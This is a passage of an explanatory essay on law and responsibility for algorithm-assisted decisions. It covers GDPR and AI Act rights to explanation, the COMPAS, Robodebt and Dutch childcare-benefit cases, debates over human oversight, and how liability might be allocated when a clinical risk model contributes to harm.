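This test measures how much a score influences decisions, not whether people use it well. A bank may follow a well-calibrated score closely because its employees have nothing useful to add. If they began overruling it on hunches, the score would look less like an automated decision, but the lending decisions would probably get worse. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, though a court looking only at their override rate would find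 plenty of human involvement.

The judgment also concerned a scoring company, a bank and a customer. It does not settle whether a hospital's own model makes the decision when the hospital's doctors nearly always follow it.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR that could change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that they would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise draft by the national governments appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments were still a proposal in mid-November, when Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) reported criticism that they would weaken workers' data rights.

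### What explanation a person can demand

The Court considered explanations of automated assessments in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was good, contradicting the result the phone company had received.

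The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not satisfy this duty, and the complexity of the firm's system did not excuse it from explaining.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a firm might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she has lived there for five, she can see that the record is wrong and prove it. Similarly, child-welfare staff in Allegheny County could compare faulty scores with the family's file. But the applicant couldn't learn from this explanation whether people with her score default as often as the firm predicts.

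If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

These rights depend on the decision being solely automated, or on a score being so influential that it counts as an automated decision itself. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions made by a person, if the deployer takes them "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. Anyone significantly and adversely affected can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. AlgoSoc notes that this right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide a right to an explanation.

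Article 86 applies to only some of the uses listed in Annex III. A patient has no right under it if the appendicitis software is high-risk only because it is a medical device. She would have to rely on other law to find out what part the software played.

The starting date of the Article 86 right is also unclear. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, explains that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not move, and the postponement does not mention Article 86. On that reading, the right already applies. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act exempts older high-risk systems that have not changed significantly. The right may therefore have little practical effect before then.

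### The United States and Canada

American federal law gives software companies a reason to make clinical recommendations transparent. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports health professionals' decisions does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. To qualify for this exemption, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

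The FDA's 2022 guidance said that, to make this review possible, companies should describe the software's inputs, logic, underlying data and validation results in language the intended user can understand. Software that gives a risk score for a specific disease still came under FDA review, so a model that gave a doctor the output "30% risk of appendicitis" would have been covered, however clear its explanation. The FDA's January 2026 revision was more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate.

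The statutory test is whether a clinician could check the recommendation, which presumes that someone who can check will not simply defer. The *JAMA* trial casts doubt on that assumption, because explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased models. A stricter test, in line with Fok's argument, would be whether checking a recommendation takes much less effort than making the decision from scratch.

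A federal rule issued in 2024 required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the purpose, training data, validity, fairness and maintenance of its predictive tools. A hospital considering a sepsis model could use this information to check whether anyone had tested it elsewhere. The rule set no minimum accuracy. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing the disclosure requirements to reduce the burden on developers.

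States have made rules for particular decisions. Since January 2025, California has prohibited health insurers from letting an algorithm deny or delay care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make the final decision, but an insurer could still give them an algorithm's recommendation and allow only two minutes to approve it.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to systems used by federal agencies, including those that only assist an official. Before using a system, the agency must complete a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, based on how serious and reversible its effects on people could be. The agency must also test the system for bias and other faults before launch and monitor its results afterwards. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

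French law is stricter for courts. According to Barot, it rules out judicial decisions based on automated processing.

### Average accuracy and confidence in one case

The texts give different people different kinds of information.

| Text | Who must receive what | Accuracy or confidence | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployer: purpose, limits and risks. Some affected people: the system's role | Declared accuracy, with the measures used | Interpret, override, stop |
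| GDPR | Affected person: how the system used their data | Appropriate statistical methods | Intervene on request, in some cases |
| US exemption for clinical software | Clinician: the basis of the recommendation | No fixed measure | Review the basis independently |
| Canadian directive | Affected person: notice and an explanation | Testing and monitoring | Make the final decision at high impact levels |

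The GDPR's text on statistical accuracy is in its preamble. In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a national law permitting automated decisions must require "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and measures that minimise errors. The German law at issue was more specific about probabilities, allowing a company to use a score to decide on a contract only if the data were demonstrably relevant to the probability under a scientifically recognised statistical method. This comes close to requiring calibration, but a recognised method can still give probabilities that are wrong for the people it is used on.

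The AI Act arguably requires calibration without naming it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret a system's output correctly. If a system displays "30%" for a group of patients and 60% of them have appendicitis, no doctor can interpret the number correctly from the display. A provider could reply that it meant the number only as a ranking, and that the instructions explained this. Recital 74, part of the Act's preamble, refers only to the "expected level of performance metrics", which doesn't settle the dispute, but the missing technical standards could settle it.

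A law that directly required calibration would need careful wording. A limit on the expected calibration error would not be enough, because a provider could meet it by giving every patient the average risk. A provider also cannot promise calibration at hospitals with different patients. A workable rule would require the provider to state whether its numbers are meant as probabilities and to publish a reliability diagram. The deployer would then check the calibration on its own cases.

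### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, surveyed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could depart from the algorithm, and some required officials' involvement to be "meaningful". All relied on people to catch the algorithm's mistakes, but Green concluded from the experimental evidence that people are mostly unable to do so.

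He considers such rules worse than useless because they let an agency adopt a faulty tool it could not otherwise justify, by promising that an official will check each case. The check doesn't work, but the promise makes the tool look safe and draws attention away from the people who chose the tool.

Barot describes a 2019 experiment by Green in which participants estimated defendants' risk of reoffending with an algorithm's help. They did worse than the algorithm alone and could not judge its accuracy or their own. Their biases also amplified the algorithm's.

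Green would require an agency to produce evidence that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this evidence, and a democratic body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm.

The evidence only partly supports Green's premise. Radiologists were mostly swayed by wrong mammogram suggestions, but the Allegheny staff, who had records to check, were less likely to follow faulty scores. These mixed results weaken the claim that oversight doesn't work, but they are also a further reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

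One answer in defence of the current rules comes from Barot, who reads much of the same research but draws the milder conclusion that organisations should give decision-makers the tools and knowledge to tell when to follow an algorithm. But the tools tried so far, such as explanations and confidence values, have had mixed results, so an agency that chose this course would still need evidence that its own tools worked.

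Human involvement may matter for reasons other than accuracy. A woman refused a loan may want someone to hear that her debts came from an illness, and the GDPR protects her right to give her view in some cases. Green's argument about catching errors doesn't apply to this reason. But a hearing is worth little if the employee who hears her always confirms the score, so the agency or bank should at least know how often hearings change the result.

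The AI Act regulates accuracy, data and risk management before a system goes on sale, so it does not rely on human oversight alone. However, the accuracy that a provider must declare is that of the system itself. A hospital could therefore have an accurate figure for the model but no evidence of how its doctors perform when using it.

The most practical objection is the cost of trials. Suppose doctors alone are right about 80% of patients and a hospital hopes that a model will raise this to 85%. The hospital would need roughly 900 patients with the model and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A trial that size is feasible for a large hospital but not for a small county agency. A strict rule might also keep out a useful tool while leaving in place untested, unaided judgement, which Meehl's successors found is often worse than a formula. Agencies could share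 the cost by pooling trials, but each would still have to monitor its own results, as the sepsis model shows.

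## Who answers when a combined decision is wrong

Suppose the model puts a man's risk of appendicitis at 5%, the doctor sends him home, and his appendix bursts that night. He may want to know why she sent him home, who was at fault, and who will pay for the harm. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it, and blaming someone means judging that they behaved badly. Compensation is money paid for the harm, and the law sometimes requires it from people who did nothing wrong. The doctor could be the only one able to explain the decision, even if an engineer she has never met was at fault and the hospital's insurer pays.

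### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision. The file containing the scores also included a warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

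Loomis appealed, partly because he could not challenge a formula that its maker kept secret. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his history, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and argue that the score was wrong. He could therefore have corrected an error in the number of arrests, but he couldn't find out how much each arrest affected his score. His expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

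The judge later stated that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted this. He may well have been right, but nobody can check. The case of the analysts who left the AI agent out of their reasons suggests that an honest person can misjudge how much a machine's advice influenced them. If the judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the risk report, that record would have been much better evidence.

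The court ruled that a score may inform a sentence but not determine it, and that judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. This makes it hard for a defendant to prove that a score changed the sentence, because a judge can usually point to a serious crime or a long record. The court also required future reports to warn judges that the formula is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result, but her colleagues had refused to let COMPAS's developer file a brief explaining the tool, and she wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem".

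Nobody established that Loomis's COMPAS score was wrong. The company that made COMPAS knew the weights behind the score. The state's corrections department, which had adopted the tool in 2012, could have tested it locally before any judge saw a score, and the sentencing judge could have ignored Loomis's score. If the score was wrong and affected his sentence, only Loomis bore the consequences.

### Robodebt

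Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple arithmetic, unlike COMPAS, whose formula was secret. The scheme's software spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would assign her A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000. If she couldn't explain the difference with evidence, the government would declare that she owed it money.

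Officers had previously checked about 20,000 such files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's extracts from the official inquiry. Under the scheme, software did most of this work, and people on benefits had to disprove the debt. The inquiry called the system's rules "extremely rigid", with no ability to depart from set actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The scheme's design therefore worked against any officer who doubted a debt.

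People higher up knew far more. The government had received legal advice that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt, and a tribunal had repeatedly rejected debts calculated this way. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) found that the lack of a legal basis was clear by 2017 at the latest, more than two years before the scheme ended. By the time it ended, the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

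Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme, but the attempt to hold individuals to account had limited results. The inquiry found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible when the scheme began and later prime minister, "allowed Cabinet to be misled". He rejected the finding completely, as The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023) reported. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the inquiry had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because their key admissions were not admissible in a criminal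 trial. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

Compensation came from public funds. In June 2026 the court approved A$475 million, on top of refunds and an earlier settlement of about A$112 million. About 125,000 claimants had registered (The New Daily, 2026). After a A$35 million commission for the company that financed the lawsuit, the average payment is roughly A$3,500. Payments that need individual assessment will not start until mid-2028 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), almost thirteen years after the scheme began.

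Robodebt's method was easy to understand, and people with the power to stop it had been told it was unlawful, so neither calibration nor a better explanation for front-line staff would have fixed the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare-benefit scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model approved low-risk applications automatically and sent the riskiest to an official, who received no information about why an application had scored highly. The official made the final decision and could label the applicant a fraudster. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a case, before anyone had reviewed it.

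The model's several dozen risk factors included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government argued that this did not count as using nationality as a risk factor, and that investigators had not shown that officials ended benefits because of nationality. Amnesty International replied that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model selected people for investigation. An official could treat every file the same way and still take part in discrimination, because foreigners were more likely to be selected.

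The rules that officials applied were also harsh. The authority could reclaim all the benefits a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. It automatically treated anyone who owed more than €3,000 as grossly negligent or dishonest and denied them the right to repay in instalments. It also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Under these rules and incentives, small mistakes would have ruined families even if the risk score had been accurate and well explained.

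Parents knew they had been wrongly accused, but the authority refused to tell them what they had supposedly done wrong. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could push people into serious debt. Senior officials and ministers could have changed the rules, and the officials reviewing cases could at least have refused to label people as fraudsters. The families bore the consequences, including evictions, illness and divorce. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, and the state promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent. By that summer about 42,000 people had come forward, of whom 19,000 had received the money. In 2024 an official report warned that it could happen again, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

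### The moral crumple zone

The American anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The term compares the human nearest to the failure to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

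One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light seemed to show that a valve had closed, but it indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and much of the blame went to the operators. Another example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise.

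In both cases the operators made real mistakes and bore some responsibility. But Elish's examples show that having the final say is a poor measure of control. To control a decision, a person also needs the right information, enough time, and the authority to act. The Dutch official had the authority but not the information. A doctor with four minutes per patient may have both but not enough time.

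The benefit scandals only partly fit her idea. The employees closest to the decisions escaped most of the public blame, some of which eventually reached ministers. But for years the authorities blamed the people being judged, treating them as cheats when the system was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person gets blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that sometimes there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the harm a machine does, and he called this a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control, but a machine that learns from data may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.

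One reply is that somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine. The owner of a tiger can't predict whom it will bite, but can fairly be held responsible for keeping it. This argument is convincing when a hospital skipped local testing. It is less convincing if the hospital did every test that seemed reasonable and the model failed in a group of patients nobody had thought to check.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are several responsibility gaps, because responsibility includes culpability, the duty to explain oneself, accountability to the public and the duty to prevent future harm. A gap in one need not be a gap in the others. In the case of the untested group, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the hospital can still explain what happened, compensate the patient and correct the model. The law can also decide in advance who will pay, even if the question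 of blame remains unsettled.

The argument is weak in the Robodebt case, where people could understand the calculation and had been warned about it. It may be stronger for complex models, but failing to find the people responsible doesn't prove that no one was.

### What mock jurors punish

Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's choice of treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected its advice. When the system recommended standard care, jurors were more lenient towards a doctor who followed it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not earn the doctor similar leniency.

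Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment about radiologists with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, compared with about 73% when an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and about 50% when the system had missed it too. The gap between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, so the clearer effect is that participants blamed the radiologist more for overruling a correct warning.

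When participants also learned how often the system's warnings were false, the share siding with the patient fell from about 73% to about 49%. The effect was weaker in a second scenario about lung cancer, but it still shows a benefit of transparency that is unrelated to improving the diagnosis. A missed warning looks less damning in hindsight to someone who knows that the software also raises many false alarms.

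These results give doctors a reason to agree with the machine, especially when it flags a problem. A radiologist who dismisses a warning risks a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill. If she accepts a false warning, the patient has an unnecessary scan and probably never sues. She therefore has a reason to accept warnings she doubts. When the software finds nothing and she suspects a bleed, agreeing with it protects her much less, since half of the jurors still sided with the patient. These incentives probably lead to more precautionary scans rather than blind agreement. Albright suggested that fear of blame may also have led judges in Kentucky to follow recommendations.

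The experiments are limited because participants read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. But a doctor may respond to what she expects jurors to do, even if her expectation is wrong.

### Three ways to allocate responsibility

Traditionally, the professional remains fully responsible. She examined the patient, she could have rejected the recommendation, and the patient can ask her why she didn't. Full responsibility gives her a strong reason to check, and nobody can avoid responsibility by blaming the computer. This argument is persuasive when she ignored something she could see, but much less so when the model was miscalibrated, because she can't detect that from one patient. Holding her responsible for errors she couldn't have found would encourage her to avoid the model or order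 a scan for everyone.

Another view is that **the organisation should answer for the whole system**. The hospital chose the model, the threshold and the number of patients per doctor. It can compare predictions with outcomes across thousands of cases, and it has insurance. If it must pay whatever the cause, it can't save money by understaffing the emergency department and then blaming a tired doctor. The main objection is that a small hospital may have little power to inspect or change the software. A doctor may also take less care if the hospital always pays, although the hospital can still discipline her and the licensing board can revoke her licence.

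The third option is **strict liability for the provider**, which means that the company pays for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. The company knows the software best, can fix a fault for every customer at once, and can include the cost of claims in its price. An injured patient would not have to identify who was careless, but would still have to show that there was a defect, and a wrong prediction isn't necessarily one. Among patients correctly given a 5% risk of illness, about one in 20 is ill, and harm to that patient comes from a decision made under uncertainty rather than from a faulty product. Strict liability could also lead providers to make their software raise too many alarms, because they would pay for missed illnesses while hospitals would pay for needless scans.

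### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU has chosen strict liability for some of these cases. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones. The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A provider can also be liable for defects that arise later from its updates, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

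The directive helps people who can't examine the software themselves. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A mistake by the doctor doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient, though the company may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital under national law.

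The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination as such. The man with the burst appendix could claim under it, but it wouldn't compensate a woman wrongly refused a loan, and it wouldn't have compensated Loomis for extra years in prison.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people who sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that a hospital was careless in how it used a sound model therefore still depend on each country's own rules.

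### One burst appendix, four causes

In the earlier example, the doctor sent a man home because the screen showed a 5% risk. If his risk was really 20%, given everything the hospital could have found out, there are four different ways the screen could have come to show 5%.

- **A miscalibrated model.** Wherever hospitals use it, 20% of the patients to whom it gives 5% have appendicitis.
- **The wrong population.** The provider built the model for family doctors, 5% of whose patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis. The hospital installed it in an emergency department where 20% do. If the illness looks the same in both places, a correct 5% in the first becomes 20% in the second.
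- **An ignored warning.** The screen stated that the blood count was missing and the estimate was unreliable. The doctor closed the message without ordering the test.
- **No time to check.** The model was right about the facts it had. An examination would have revealed a rigid abdomen, but the doctor had four minutes for each patient.

| Cause | Professional responsible | Organisation responsible | Provider strictly liable | Records that would show it |
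|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated model | Doctor, though she couldn't have known | Hospital, which may recover the cost from the provider | Provider | Predictions and outcomes for many patients |
| Wrong population | Doctor, though the hospital chose the model | Hospital | Provider only if it encouraged this use or gave poor instructions | Instructions for use, purchase and installation records |
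| Ignored warning | Doctor | Hospital, which may discipline her | Provider only if the warning was badly designed | Log of what the screen showed and what she clicked |
| No time to check | Doctor, though the hospital set her workload | Hospital | Nobody | Staff rota, patient numbers, time spent on each case |

The doctor saw the same 5% in the first two cases, so questioning her would not reveal the cause. The outcomes of 100 similar patients would show whether the number was wrong. If 5% were right, about five of them would have appendicitis, and a count of about 20 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the hospital would also need results from family doctors' practices to tell whether the model was bad or was good but used in the wrong place.

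In the third case, the doctor may be at fault, but that depends on how often the warning appears and how her colleagues respond to it. If the log shows that it appears for 70% of patients and every doctor in the department routinely closes it, the warning is nearly useless, and the provider or the hospital should have noticed. If it appears once a week and her colleagues always order the test, her decision is much harder to justify.

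Strict liability for the provider leaves the patient with nothing in the fourth case and perhaps in the second and third. Making the doctor responsible always gives the patient someone to sue, but it punishes the doctor for problems with the hospital's staffing or the provider's statistics. The fairest arrangement is probably for the hospital to compensate the patient first and then recover the money from the provider if the product was defective. The doctor would still have to explain what she saw and why she acted, but would deserve blame only for what she had the information, time and authority to do differently. This arrangement would be harder on small hospitals, which would need insurance in case the provider went bankrupt.

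All of this depends on records surviving until somebody asks for them. Under the new directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. Under the AI Act's future rules, a hospital may be able to delete the software's logs after six months, unless other law requires it to keep them. The patient's medical file would probably survive, but it might record only the doctor's decision to send him home and not the 5% figure she saw on the screen.
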